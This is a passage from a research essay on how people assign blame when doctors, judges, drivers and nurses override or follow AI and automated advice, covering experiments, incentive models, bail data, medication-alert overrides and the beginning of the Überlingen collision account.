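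Failing to correct a machine is not the same as overriding it, but the comparison matters to anyone who can override one. In the first study, Hank scored 87 for overriding a correct car and 73 for leaving a wrong one alone. In the second, he scored 83 and 70. Some of that difference probably reflects a common feeling that killing someone by acting is worse than letting them die. A backup driver who is unsure what to do can therefore expect less blame for doing nothing. Awad and colleagues raise the possibility that drivers will train themselves not to correct a machine's mistakes.

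Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people blame machines more than humans. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that participants blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, even in situations that were harder for the vehicle. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that participants assigned equal blame whether a person or a machine had violated a norm. Their 628 participants read about people and machines that acted independently in driving, medicine and military operations. In the last of their three studies, more blame for one party was associated with less blame for the other.

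That pattern fits the bad interventions, in which only one driver broke an obvious rule. When a person overrides a machine that was right, only the person has made a mistake, so there is no blame to assign to the machine. The studies with contrary results mostly concern machines that made mistakes.

### Blame for having an override

People also blame a person more for a machine's mistake when that person could have taken over. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) compared autonomous systems that had a manual mode with otherwise identical ones that did not. In one scenario, described in Dinerstein's *The Illusion of Control* (2024), 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car that swerved into traffic and badly hurt two drivers. Half read that the car could only drive itself, and the others read that it had a manual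 mode but the owner had chosen the autonomous one. The second group condemned the owner more and held the manufacturer less liable, though both groups held the manufacturer more liable than the owner.

The researchers found the same effect with a surgical robot that cut an artery, an AI radiologist that missed an early cancer, and a financial program that lost a widow's savings. In another study, 454 Americans read about a car that injured a child. Participants blamed the person more when the car had a manual mode, even when they had read that the AI was less likely to make mistakes than a human. They seemed to believe the person could have done better at that particular moment.

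Being in no state to take over does not seem to reduce a person's blame much. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants accepted that a driver whose mind had wandered was less aware of the road and less able to intervene, but they still blamed mainly the driver. Similarly, in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants judged the supervisor of a supervised AI to be more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one.

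In all these cases the AI was wrong and the person did not step in. The studies show that a hospital or carmaker can shift some blame to its users by giving them an override, even if they cannot use it well. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. The studies do not test whether the same thing happens when a person overrides an AI that was right. Having an override could hardly increase blame in that case, because without it the person could not have caused the harm.

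### Warning systems in cars

A warning system resembles a medical AI more than a self-driving car does, because it informs a driver who stays in control. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) describes a driver who reaches a junction in bad visibility while another car, which has priority, approaches from the right. The driver has an AI assistant that gives spoken instructions or makes the steering wheel vibrate. The versions differ in whether the assistant is active and whether the cars crash. The 746 participants rated how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible, from −100 to +100.

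After a crash, the driver's responsibility rating was 28 points lower if the assistant had been active, and the assistant's was 47 points higher. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated. A follow-up study with 194 people replaced the AI assistant with a non-AI device that did the same job. Participants did not hold this device more responsible when it was active. They described both the device and the AI as tools, but assigned responsibility only to the AI.

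The evidence is weaker on whether the AI reduces the driver's responsibility. Even with the plain device active, the driver's rating fell by 17 points. This change was not significant in the researchers' model (p = 0.16), but their confidence interval for it excludes zero. The 28-point fall with an AI is not reliably larger. The comparison case may explain both falls, because it described a car whose assistant was inactive rather than a car without one. Some participants may have thought the driver should have had it on.

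The AI also received more credit than blame. An active assistant scored 86 points higher when the driver avoided the accident than when the cars crashed, while the driver's own rating hardly changed. Longin and colleagues compare this to a bias that earlier researchers found with human advisers, who also got more credit for good results than blame for bad ones.

The article's summary of the story does not specify what the active assistant did before the crash. It may have given a correct warning that the driver ignored, or one that was too late or wrong. If the warning was correct, the driver's lower rating would be the reverse of an AI penalty, because ignoring good advice would have made the driver seem less responsible. If it was late or wrong, the assistant contributed to the crash and participants were right to hold it partly responsible. The study is therefore good evidence that people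 divide responsibility between a driver and an AI, but it cannot show how they judge a driver who rejects correct advice.

### A judge who rejects an algorithm's advice

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, had participants read about a judge who grants probation to a repeat drunk driver. The defendant then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. In one version the judge decides alone. In another, an algorithm recommends prison and the judge disagrees. In a third, the algorithm recommends probation and the judge agrees. Other participants read versions in which the advice came from an experienced probation officer, or from the officer and the algorithm together.

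Legal scholars had predicted that a judge who followed an algorithm could pass some of the blame to it, while a judge who rejected a correct warning would be blamed more. The first study tested this with 2,765 people from two samples representative of the US population, who rated the judge's blame from 1 to 10. Compared with deciding alone, rejecting the algorithm's advice raised blame by about 6% of the scale, and agreeing with it raised blame by about 9%. Participants blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result.

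The difference between 6% and 9% was not statistically significant. It also did not matter whether the advice came from the algorithm, the probation officer or both. Participants were therefore not reacting to the override itself or to the algorithm. They were slightly harder on a judge who had received any advice than on one who had received none, but this may be partly an effect of wording, because the researchers phrased the versions with advice somewhat differently from the version without it. The advice had no effect on whether participants would vote for the judge.

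A second study in 2022 repeated the three main versions with 1,423 new participants. The effects went in the same direction but were smaller, and none was statistically significant. On average, then, an algorithm appears to make little or no difference to how harshly the public views a judge who overrides it.

Participants differed in ways that average doesn't show. The researchers had asked participants how much they trusted seven types of expert. When the judge decided alone, this trust was unrelated to blame. When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, the participants who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33% more than those who trusted them least. When the judge agreed with the algorithm, they blamed the judge about 17% less, but this trend was not statistically significant.

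Ozer and colleagues' explanation is that people treat an algorithm much like any other expert. People who trust experts think the judge ignored good advice, while those who distrust experts think the judge was right to decide independently, even though the decision ended badly. Only the participants with the highest trust, a minority of the sample, blamed the overriding judge more than a judge who had no advice. But the researchers measured trust rather than assigning it at random, so people who trust experts may also differ in other ways that affect blame.

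Trust in experts might work differently for doctors. The judge overruled an expert system on a question that many people think calls for wisdom or mercy. A radiologist who rejects an AI's flag is also an expert, so a juror who trusts experts has reason to side with either the radiologist or the AI.

The second study also suggested why agreeing with the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. Participants who read that the judge had agreed were more likely to think the judge should have relied more on their own judgment, and people who thought so blamed the judge more. Participants' comments were consistent with this explanation; one wrote of judges that "they hold the office". The researchers estimated that this belief accounted for about 66% of the effect of agreement, but they warn that such estimates are fragile. The total effect was also small.

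The algorithm was right only in the sense that the defendant went on to kill someone. The death does not show that most defendants with the same record should go to prison. The design also covers only overrides in which the judge rejects a recommendation of prison, because no equivalent story could show that a judge was wrong to imprison someone.

### People who share a task with an AI

Several recent experiments examine how people divide responsibility when a person and an AI work together. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with about 1,800 people. In the story, a bank employee processes loan applications with a teammate, either another person or an AI, and something goes wrong. In one study, the team discriminates against applicants. Participants are not told which of the two caused the problem.

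Participants held the employee more responsible when the teammate was an AI, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. They did so even when the researchers asked them to imagine being the employee, although people usually prefer to blame someone else. The researchers' best explanation was that participants thought the AI had less autonomy. They saw it as working within limits that others had set, and saw the human as the one with real discretion. Whether participants thought the AI had a mind did not explain the effect.

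*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) compared the blame people gave an AI system with the blame they gave its user. In its first experiment, 50 participants gave the AI an average of 78 out of 100 and the user 45. This seems to contradict the other paper's finding, but that paper compared a person who had an AI teammate with a person who had a human one. A user could receive less blame than the AI and still receive more than they would have with a human teammate.

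Neither result transfers directly to an override. In the bank stories, participants have to guess who made the mistake, whereas after an override the record shows that the AI was right and the person rejected its answer. But if people see the human as the one with discretion even when the cause of a mistake is unclear, they are unlikely to excuse someone who used that discretion to reject a correct answer.

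How much discretion people have also affects how they judge themselves. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 participants supervised a simulated drone through ten critical situations. An AI let them choose from all six possible actions, or from only four, two or one. Those with a single option felt less responsible if the drone crashed. They did not hold the AI or its developer any more responsible, so they left some of the responsibility unassigned. An expert who can override an AI has at least two options, and so should feel more like the participants who had a choice.

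Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026), in *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?*, found that participants who believed automation should be perfect put more blame on the AI and less on the human analyst after a joint failure. After an override, the same belief could lead people to blame the human more and the AI less, because rejecting a system that hardly ever makes mistakes looks reckless. The study had only 48 participants, too few to support much more than that suggestion.

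Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, found that simple explanations of an AI's harmful decision had no effect on how much people blamed the AI, its developers or its users. People blamed developers and users more only when the explanation was plainly discriminatory, such as one based on race. An explanation could matter more if the AI's advice was correct and an expert rejected it despite being given a good reason to accept it.

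### Why doctors, judges and drivers may get different results

Three of the experiments allow a rough comparison with the same error made without AI. The last column gives each result in standard deviations, which measure the size of an effect relative to the spread of people's answers.

| Case | Comparison | Question | Change in blame | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist misses a bleed the AI found | Same miss without AI | Did the radiologist meet the duty of care? | +16.6 percentage points | about 0.4 |
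| Judge rejects correct advice (first study) | Same sentence without advice | Blame, 1 to 10 | +6% of the scale | about 0.2 |
| Person overrides a correct car (second study) | Same swerve by a lone driver | Blame and causation, 0 to 100 | −1.5 points | about −0.05 |

The penalty looks twice as large for the radiologist as for the judge, but both estimates are imprecise. The likely range is about 0.1 to 0.7 for the radiologist and 0.05 to 0.3 for the judge. The ranges overlap so much that the true penalties could be the same. It is clearer that the driver's penalty is smaller than the radiologist's.

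Some of the apparent disagreement in this research arises because the studies compared different things. The manual-mode studies measured the effect of a person having been able to override a machine, and the bank studies measured the effect of replacing a human colleague with an AI. Neither effect is an estimate of the AI penalty.

An AI's support can affect how people judge doctors and judges differently. In the chemotherapy experiments, American adults rated a doctor who gave the standard dose more favourably if the AI had recommended it. In the equivalent comparison from the probation study, a judge who granted probation with the algorithm's support received no less blame than one who granted it against the algorithm's advice. People may expect doctors to use the best available instruments but expect judges to decide for themselves.

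The professions are also held to different standards. The mock jurors in the radiology experiment had to decide whether the radiologist had met a professional duty of care, which meant imagining what other radiologists would have done. The participants in the other experiments only had to say how much they blamed Hank or the sentencing judge. Someone can blame a judge for a pedestrian's death while believing that most judges would have passed the same sentence. American judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their sentences, so juries don't normally apply a standard of care to those decisions, though public blame can still matter at an election.

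The same change of opinion can look larger or smaller depending on the scale. Without AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient with the brain bleed, so many of them were probably close to undecided, and a small change of opinion could flip their answers. On a 100-point scale, the same change might move the average by only a few points. Hank's ratings were already so close to the end of the scale that they could barely move further. The driving studies also combined blame with causation, and a person who swerves into a pedestrian causes the death to the same extent whatever the car had decided.

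The results can also depend on whether participants are asked about responsibility or punishment. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports that participants held people more responsible for selfish behaviour if those people had followed an AI's advice rather than a person's, but did not punish them more.

How visible the error was without the AI most likely explains the differences, though no experiment has tested this directly. Most people cannot read a CT scan, so the AI's finding may persuade them that a careful radiologist would have seen the bleed. Readers of Hank's story already know that a man was standing in the other lane, so the car's decision adds nothing. The judge's case lies in between. The AI's recommendation of prison suggests that the defendant's record contained warning signs, but it cannot show that the judge overlooked anything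 certain, because the crime had not happened yet.

A driving experiment could test this with the earlier example of a driver who cancels the car's braking at night and hits a pedestrian. Some participants would read that version, and others would read about the same crash in a car without automatic braking. The researchers would then repeat both versions in daylight, with the pedestrian in plain view. If visibility explains the results, drivers should face an AI penalty at night and little or none during the day.

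## How fear of blame and required reasons change decisions

A radiologist who expects harsher blame for rejecting a correct flag may start accepting flags that look wrong. Fear of blame can therefore affect many more patients than the few whose cases reach a court or committee. Hospitals and courts also influence decisions when they require experts to write down why they departed from advice.

### When doubtful advice is safer to follow

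Suppose an expert and an AI give different answers, and one of them is right. The expert thinks there is a probability q that their own answer is right. A wrong answer costs the expert c, which includes concern for the patient as well as any trouble that follows. If the wrong answer also went against the AI's advice, the expert bears an extra cost b in blame. Overriding is the cheaper choice only if

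(1 − q)(c + b) < qc

The left side is the expected loss from overriding, and the right side is the expected loss from following the advice. The expert will therefore override only if q is greater than (c + b)/(2c + b). Without extra blame, that threshold is 50%. If b equals c, so that a wrong override is twice as bad for the expert as any other error, the threshold rises to 67%.

One of the doctors in the earlier calculations was 95% sure of a diagnosis but tended to make the same mistakes as the AI. After the AI disagreed, this doctor still had a 58% chance of being right. In 100 such disagreements, overriding the AI leads to 42 wrong diagnoses and following it leads to 58. But if the doctor is blamed twice as much for a wrong override as for wrongly following the AI, the 42 errors count as 84, and the doctor follows the AI. The 16 extra errors would be hard to notice because each one would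 match the AI's advice.

The same penalty can also prevent mistakes. Another doctor in those calculations gave the AI's evidence half its proper weight, felt 57% sure and was right only 31% of the time. With a threshold of 67%, that doctor would also follow the AI, usually correctly. Extra blame therefore makes decisions worse when experts judge their own chances accurately, but can improve them when experts are overconfident. Some courts might benefit from extra blame, since about 90% of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm.

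The real size of the penalty is uncertain. Mock jurors in the brain bleed experiment found against the radiologist about 30% more often when the AI had found the bleed than when there was no AI. If the penalty for a wrong override were 30% larger than for any other error, an expert would need to be about 57% sure to override, and the doctor who was 58% sure would still do so. But experts act on the penalty they expect. For *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, Stroud, Curtis and colleagues (2025) interviewed 42 psychiatrists and family doctors, whose worries about AI included legal liability and misguided clinical judgment.

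### Advice as a reference point

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this problem. A designer chooses when an algorithm recommends a safe action and when it recommends a risky one. A person then decides, using the recommendation and some information that the algorithm lacks. The designer and the person want the same results, except that the person suffers an extra loss for an error made by going against the recommendation.

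In the scan case, the safe action after a flag is to order a check, and the risky one is to sign the report without it. The earlier threshold for ordering a check was a 4.8% chance of a bleed, or 1/(1 + 20), because a missed bleed was weighted as 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary check. Suppose the radiologist also fears blame for missing a flagged bleed, and this fear adds another 20 to that weight. The threshold then falls to 1/(1 + 20 + 20), or 2.4%.

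For the product whose flags were false three quarters of the time, a rejected flag had a 3.4% chance of being right. A radiologist who feared blame and ordered a check on all 295 rejected flags would find ten bleeds, but the unnecessary checks would do 285 units of harm. Ordering no checks would miss the ten bleeds and do 200 units of harm, so checking every rejected flag does more harm overall.

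McLaughlin and Spiess prove that people follow recommendations more often as the extra loss from wrongly overriding them grows. In some settings, people make worse decisions with a recommendation than without one because they stop acting on their own knowledge. The effect can be especially large in hard cases, where an error is likely whichever option the person chooses.

They suggest that the algorithm should less often recommend the option people are afraid to reject, and should give no recommendation when it is least certain. A person who receives no advice cannot get into trouble for rejecting it. In their model, however, everyone understands what a missing recommendation means. A radiologist might think an unflagged scan is clear, so the software would have to label scans as uncertain when it withholds a recommendation.

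McLaughlin and Spiess derive the extra loss from loss aversion as well as from blame. Loss aversion is the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and here the recommendation is the point of comparison. Doctors might therefore still follow the software too often at a hospital that promised never to punish an override.

### Avoiding the advice

A doctor who fears the consequences of rejecting advice can also avoid asking for it. Dai and Singh, in *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, model a doctor who first decides whether to consult an AI and then chooses between a standard and a nonstandard treatment. The doctor cares about the patient, income and liability.

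They compare two legal schemes. In the first, which resembles current law, standard care protects the doctor, and the AI's advice is evidence for one side or the other. In the second, the AI's advice becomes the standard of care, so the doctor is liable for harm if they depart from it in any way and protected if they follow it.

Under both schemes, the doctor has a reason to use the AI for patients whose treatment is already fairly clear, because the AI will probably agree and the doctor earns a fee for using it. When the treatment is less clear, the AI's advice would be more useful, but the doctor may avoid it because the AI is more likely to disagree. Making the AI's advice the standard of care reduces this avoidance for some patients and increases it for others, so neither scheme is better for everyone.

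Making an AI more accurate can discourage people from using it. Suppose a doctor intends to keep to their own plan whatever the AI recommends, and that plan is wrong for 50 patients in 1,000. An AI that is right 90% of the time would contradict the doctor in 45 of those cases, and one that is right 99% of the time would do so in about 50, so using the more accurate AI creates more evidence against the doctor. This matters less in the scan case, where a hospital can run the software on every scan without asking the radiologist.

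Dai and Singh also find that insurers could reduce pointless use of the AI by paying for it only when the doctor follows its advice. But the doctor would then have to pay for it after every override, including the correct ones.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Neither model shows how strongly recommendations affect real decisions. Albright estimated this from about 131,000 cases in which Kentucky judges set bail between March 2011 and June 2013. A court officer phoned the judge within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival in jail and described the case. The officer could also report whether a checklist rated the defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again as low, moderate or high. The judge decided within minutes whether the defendant had to post money to go free.

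In June 2011, a new law began recommending lenient bail, meaning release without money, for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The checklist did not change, so judges who already heard the risk levels learned nothing new about a defendant from the recommendation. Even so, lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%.

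The recommendation may not explain all of that increase, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. Albright separated the two effects by comparing defendants just below and just above the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Before the law, lenient bail was 6.5 points more common just below the cut-off, partly because judges heard a different label. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off also had the recommendation, and the gap grew to 12.7 points. The 6.2-point difference is a first estimate of what the recommendation added.

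Albright then examined the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation did not. The results suggested that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law. Correcting for the other 20% leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Since only 16% of defendants just above the high-risk cut-off received lenient bail, the recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in cases near that cut-off. Albright put that figure at 50% in a 2024 draft, but in the 2025 version, 50% is the uncorrected increase across all low- and moderate-risk cases.

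Another comparison supports the result. Some defendants faced only misdemeanour charges and had none of the checklist's risk factors, so judges could easily see they were low risk without a label. The share of this group given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the blame judges faced for visible mistakes. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could point out that the legislature had recommended release. Albright cites New York judges who said in court that the law had forced them to release people. Departing from an assessment can expose an official to more blame. After a defendant released on low bail committed a lethal crime, a Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

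The bail data fit this explanation, but they also fit others. Albright did not measure what judges feared. Judges may have respected the recommendation because it came from a law, or they may have come to agree that too many people were in jail. Some may have found it quicker to follow the recommendation than to give a reason for departing from it. In another version of the abstract, Albright refers more broadly to a change in "the cost of certain decisions" and does not mention liability.

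The study is also better evidence about whether following advice protects judges than about whether they are punished for rejecting it. A judge who overrode the recommendation usually required money bail, and if the defendant then stayed in jail, nobody could show that release would have been safe. In the probation experiments by Ozer and colleagues, agreeing with an algorithm did not protect a judge from public blame. Kentucky's judges may have expected protection anyway, and a law may protect judges more than an algorithm does.

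Judges also continued to override the recommendation in roughly half of the cases where it applied. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. The release rate rose less than the rate of lenient bail, probably because some defendants had always been able to pay bail. Overriding was easy because a judge only had to give the officer a reason such as "flight risk".

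### Reasons for overriding medication alerts

Hospitals have much more experience with written reasons for overriding medication alerts. When a doctor orders a drug, software checks the order and displays a warning if it finds a problem such as an allergy or a dangerous combination. Most of these systems use fixed rules and are simpler than the AI that reads scans, but they also leave the final decision to the doctor.

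Doctors override most of the warnings they get from computerized order entry systems. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46% to 96%. Reviewers who checked patients' records judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. All five studies that looked at harm found more of it after inappropriate overrides.

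Three studies in this field show how much the results vary. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) covers warnings about drug combinations in 36 American primary care practices. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.4 million alerts of all kinds at two Saudi hospitals. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers alerts about drugs that are risky for patients with weak kidneys.

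| Study | Alerts overridden | Sampled overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Slight and colleagues | 60% | 68% |
| Alsaidan and colleagues | 95% | 79% |
| *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* | 78% | 29% |

The override rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how well doctors decide. The Saudi doctors overrode far more alerts than the American ones, but reviewers approved of more of their overrides. (Slight and colleagues sampled only the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, so their 68% may not apply to everyone.)

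*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* found that doctors overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of alerts about other reactions. These rates suggest that fear of blame has little effect when warnings are constant and rarely matter. A doctor faces extra blame for a wrong override only if the patient is harmed and someone connects the harm to the alert. After dismissing hundreds of warnings without incident, a doctor may stop considering that possibility.

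The recorded reasons often don't explain the override. In the Saudi hospitals, the software required doctors to choose a reason from a menu, but the menu included an option for giving no reason, which they chose for 38% of overrides. For another 43%, they chose "Physician Approved Override", which only repeats that the doctor overrode the alert. Doctors typed their own explanation in fewer than 1 in 200 cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

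A sensible reason can also be untrue. The American doctors had to select a reason to override a serious warning, and they most often said that they would monitor the patient as recommended. Slight and colleagues checked the records for 121 of these overrides that they had judged appropriate. The doctors had ordered the promised monitoring in only 43, or 36%.

But a doctor who gave no written reason may still have had one. In 80 cases, American doctors chose "other" and typed nothing. When the researchers read the patients' notes, they found a possible reason in 70 of them, often that the patient had taken both drugs together before. A hospital that judged these doctors only by what they entered in the alert would have criticised many of them unfairly.

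### What a required reason changes

Required reasons are better judged by whether they change decisions. The American pilot trial *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* tested a prompt that appeared when clinicians ordered antibiotics for certain respiratory infections. It contained a summary of the guidelines and a request for a reason, which other clinicians would see in the patient's record. If the clinician left the reason blank, the record would say "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". Clinicians who cancelled the order did not have to write anything.

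The pilot was too small to show whether the prompt worked. In a larger trial with the same method, the prompt reduced inappropriate prescribing by 7 percentage points relative to the comparison group, according to *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*.

The trial tested the rule in conditions that favoured it. The guidelines were well established, and the software did not show the prompt for patients exempted by conditions such as heart failure. Most of the orders the prompt discouraged were therefore probably mistakes. If the advice came from an AI whose flags were often wrong, the same rule could discourage good overrides as well as bad ones. The prompt may also have worked partly by reminding clinicians that experts disapproved of the prescription, as the trial's designers expected in *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology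 to improve treatment*.

American federal judges follow a similar rule in sentencing. They must state their reasons for every sentence, and must give more specific reasons in writing if they go outside the range that the sentencing guidelines recommend. In *Gall v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court added that a major departure needs a more significant justification than a minor one. Albright describes a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which found that recommended sentences influenced judges even when the recommendations had been miscalculated.

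People may still override a wrong score when they need a supervisor's approval to do so. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who screen calls about child abuse see a score that predicts the child's risk. For the highest scores, they need a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied these decisions in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), after a technical fault had produced some incorrect scores. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed approval to depart from it. They also had the caller's allegations and the family's records, which they could show the supervisor. A radiologist who can say only that a scan looks normal might find it harder to get approval.

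### Answering for the process or the result

A reviewer can ask how an expert reached a decision (process accountability) or whether the decision turned out well (outcome accountability). Outcome accountability gives experts more reason to follow advice they doubt, because every wrong override brings extra blame, while under process accountability only an override they cannot defend does. If reviewers judged the process, the doctor who was 58% sure could override the AI, record a good reason and, if the override proved wrong, expect no more trouble than for any other honest error.

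In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces people's reliance on machines by giving participants simulated flight tasks and an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. Participants who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions were less likely to go along with the aid's mistakes.

This result is consistent with the incentive model. The participants had to answer for their errors whether or not the aid had suggested them, so accountability gave them a reason to check the aid but no special reason to follow it. In the model, accountability raised c but not b. A hospital that reviewed only overrides would raise b.

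Newer experiments with AI often apply kinds of pressure other than having to explain a decision to someone. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), for example, online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine while facing time limits or the possible loss of money. The researchers expected potential losses to make people use advice more appropriately and time limits to have the opposite effect.

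Studies outside automation give mixed support for process accountability. In a 1996 study, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found that people made better-calibrated judgments when they expected to explain their procedure, while accountability for results did not help. But in a forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues found that forecasters accountable for their accuracy did better than those accountable for using good methods, and the gap grew over ten months (*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, 2017).

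The tournament differed from a typical review of an override because forecasters answered many questions and learned the results. Good and bad luck tended to even out, so accuracy was a fair measure of skill. A single override is weak evidence of a radiologist's skill, and a hospital may never learn the results of most others. If it can check hundreds of rejected flags, the share of those flags that were right is useful evidence about its radiologists and its software. In a single case, the radiologist's reasons are a better basis for blame than the result.

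A weakness of process accountability is that experts can learn to write acceptable reasons without deciding more carefully. The doctors who promised monitoring but never ordered it had given a reason that reviewers would accept. Someone has to compare the stated reason with what the expert did.

### Staff who feel unable to overrule a system

Some staff see an AI's mistake but do not think they are allowed to act on it. In a 2023 article in *The Wall Street Journal*, Lisa Bannon described Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California whose hospital used software to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The software flagged a patient with leukaemia, and Beebe was sure the warning was wrong. She could override it only with a doctor's approval, and said she would face discipline if she was mistaken. She drew the patient's blood as the protocol required, although this put him at risk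 of infection, and the warning turned out to be false.

The same article reported a survey of 1,042 nurses by the American union National Nurses United. About a quarter said that an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' interests. Of these, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. A union survey may attract nurses with complaints, so the figures are weak evidence of how common the problem is. They do show that some nurses work under rules that leave the final decision to someone else.

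A nurse lacks the final authority to override an AI warning if the rules leave her no practical choice but to follow it, or if she needs approval to reject it. If she follows a false warning because of such rules, the hospital that wrote them should explain the harm. If a doctor or supervisor refuses her approval, that person shares responsibility for the decision.

Formal permission to reject a system's advice may not be enough either. In the drone experiment described earlier, some participants had only one action to choose from. They could approve or reject it, but rejecting it left them no other way to save the drone. They rejected it in about 3% of decisions, though approval was usually sensible because the AI was nearly always right. *Don't blame me* calls such options "pseudo-choices". A nurse who can dismiss a warning but can't order a different test is in a similar position.

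Other staff override advice because they think the decision belongs to someone else. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, users overrode 60% of warnings about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, and some commented that they were leaving the matter to another physician. A large number of alerts can also make staff less attentive. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. The nurses who received more alerts may also have had busier shifts, so the alerts may not explain the whole difference.

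### Which decisions should need reasons

A hospital could require reasons for overrides only, for every decision, or for a sample of both overrides and acceptances. In the Moscow sample, the software flagged 1,349 scans and the radiologists' reports contradicted 305 of those flags. The three rules would have required these numbers of notes:

| Rule | Notes for 1,349 flagged scans | Effect on the choice |
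|---|---|---|
| Reasons for overrides only | 305 | Makes overriding more costly |
| Reasons for every decision on a flag | 1,349 | Adds the same effort to both choices |
| Reasons for a random tenth of both | about 135 | Adds the same expected effort to both choices |

**Requiring reasons for overrides only** is the usual rule for medication alerts, and it directs attention to cases where either the doctor or the alert must be wrong. But the doctor has to write the note even when the override is correct. For a minor drug interaction, writing the note might be a tenth as bad for the doctor as making an error. The doctor would then need to be 55% sure that the alert is wrong before overriding it, even with no fear of blame. The rule also doesn't require reasons from a radiologist who accepts a false flag without looking at the scan, although such a radiologist owes them too if Jongsma and Sand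 are right.

**Requiring reasons for every decision** removes that imbalance but creates far more work. Federal judges can manage it because they sentence relatively few people and spend a long time on each case. Radiologists respond to far more flags, so their notes would probably become as uninformative as many of the reasons clinicians give for overriding medication alerts.

**Requiring reasons for a sample** keeps the balance with much less writing. Radiologists who do not know which cases the hospital will choose have a reason to take care with all of them. The hospital should choose at random and ask within hours, before anyone knows how the patient fared. Otherwise it will mostly question decisions that ended badly, and hindsight will affect both the questions and the answers. A reviewer should also check the record, as Slight and colleagues did when they found the missing tests.

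A one-in-ten sample would probably include only one of the 12 flagged bleeds that the Moscow radiologists missed, so it could not replace second readings. It would also leave most radiologists without a note if a patient sued, and professional guidance already tells American doctors to document why they disagree with an AI. A hospital could meet both needs by asking for a brief note on every serious override and questioning a random sample of all decisions more closely.

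Researchers don't yet know which rule works best. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a July 2026 review, found that hospitals had tested required justifications for high-severity alerts only in single-site studies. A fair comparison would count both the correct and the mistaken overrides that each rule prevented.

The reasons also help improve the software. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) used a language model to summarise doctors' override comments so that hospitals could improve their alerts. If many radiologists write that a product keeps marking calcium as blood, the hospital can ask the maker to correct the error so that radiologists have fewer false flags to reject.

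## Accidents and lawsuits

Investigators and courts have dealt with a few disasters in which a person acted against an automated system, but none is a clear example of an expert overriding an AI that was right. The closest is a mid-air collision in 2002, in which the pilots overrode a warning system that used fixed rules written by engineers, not AI. A lawsuit against Tesla concerns a modern driver-assistance system, but the driver who overrode it was not rejecting its advice. Malpractice claims over rejected AI findings would be most like the missed bleed, but they are the hardest to find.

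### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo jet near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. Germany's air accident bureau, the BFU, compiled the official account, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the flight recorders, radar data and radio recordings.

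Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that works independently of controllers on the ground. It alerts the crew to nearby traffic and, if a collision threatens, issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

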